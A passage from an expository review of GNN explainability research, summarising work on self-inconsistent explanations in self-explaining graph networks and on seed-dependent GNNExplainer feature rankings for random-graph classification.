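Another test is to run a self-explaining GNN on its own explanation. If the explanation contains what the network uses, the network should select the same part again. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (Tai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies why it often selects a different part. An edge's score depends on the vectors of its two nodes, and those depend on their neighbours. Reducing the weight of the surrounding edges changes the messages these nodes receive, so it can change the score even though the network is the same.

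On BA-2Motif, the scores of edges in the planted motif mostly stayed the same, while the scores of some other edges changed a lot. Tai and colleagues suggest that the network has learned to score some edges consistently high or low, and that the remaining scores vary with the surroundings. When they made the penalty on explanation size very strong, the scores of motif edges also began to vary with the surroundings, and accuracy fell from about 96% to 81%.

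They use this to correct explanations by reducing the scores of unstable edges:

```
new score = first score × (1 − η × change between runs)
```

The constant η sets the strength of the correction, and negative results become zero. With η = 1, an edge that goes from 0.9 to 0.4 gets a new score of 0.45. An edge that stays at 0.8 keeps its score and now ranks above the first edge. The correction improved agreement with the expected motifs in all 16 combinations of four networks and four datasets, by up to 3.9 percentage points. It added 4–6% to the computing time, while comparing five separately trained models added about 400%. Using both methods together worked better than comparing models alone.

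The correction creates unfamiliar inputs too, so Tai and colleagues retrained the last part of each network for ten rounds on the corrected explanations. Accuracy often rose above its original level, so the retraining did more than make up for the edits. It also changed the networks, so the results are for slightly different networks from the originals.

Neither agreement with a motif nor stability proves that an explanation is faithful. In the RBGV example, the network selects the green node again when run on that node alone.

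### Different seeds, different explanations

Explanation methods applied to an ordinary GNN can also be unstable. Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov (2026), in *Assessing the explainability of Graph Neural Networks in random graphs classification task*, trained three kinds of GNN to distinguish two kinds of random graph. In one, edges join nodes at random. In the other, the Barabási–Albert model, a few nodes have very many neighbours. The GNNs received four numbers for each node: its number of neighbours, its neighbours' average number of neighbours, its clustering coefficient (how often its neighbours are connected to each other), and its core number (the largest k for which the node belongs to a subgraph where every node has at least k neighbours).

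Every GNN classified the graphs perfectly, but GNNExplainer's ranking of the four numbers varied with the type of GNN, the number of layers, the length of the node vectors and the random seed. Only the clustering coefficient was consistently unimportant. Rankings also varied when the GNNs had to distinguish randomised versions of four real networks, such as US airports and the internet.

Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov also object that the number of neighbours often wasn't the most important feature, though it is the main theoretical difference between the two kinds of graph. This objection is weaker, because a GNN could also classify the graphs well by core number. If each new node in a Barabási–Albert graph brings three edges, nearly every node has a core number of exactly 3, while core numbers vary in the other kind of graph. If the GNN used this difference, GNNExplainer's output would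 be correct if it reported core number.

The variation between seeds is more worrying, but it has two possible causes. A new seed changes the trained GNN, which may have learned to use different features, and it can also change where GNNExplainer's search ends up. Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov acknowledge that their experiment doesn't separate these causes, but one could do so by training a single GNN and running GNNExplainer on it with many seeds. If the rankings still varied, the variation would come from GNNExplainer's search. If they agreed, the differences would come from the GNNs, and each explanation might be correct for its own model.
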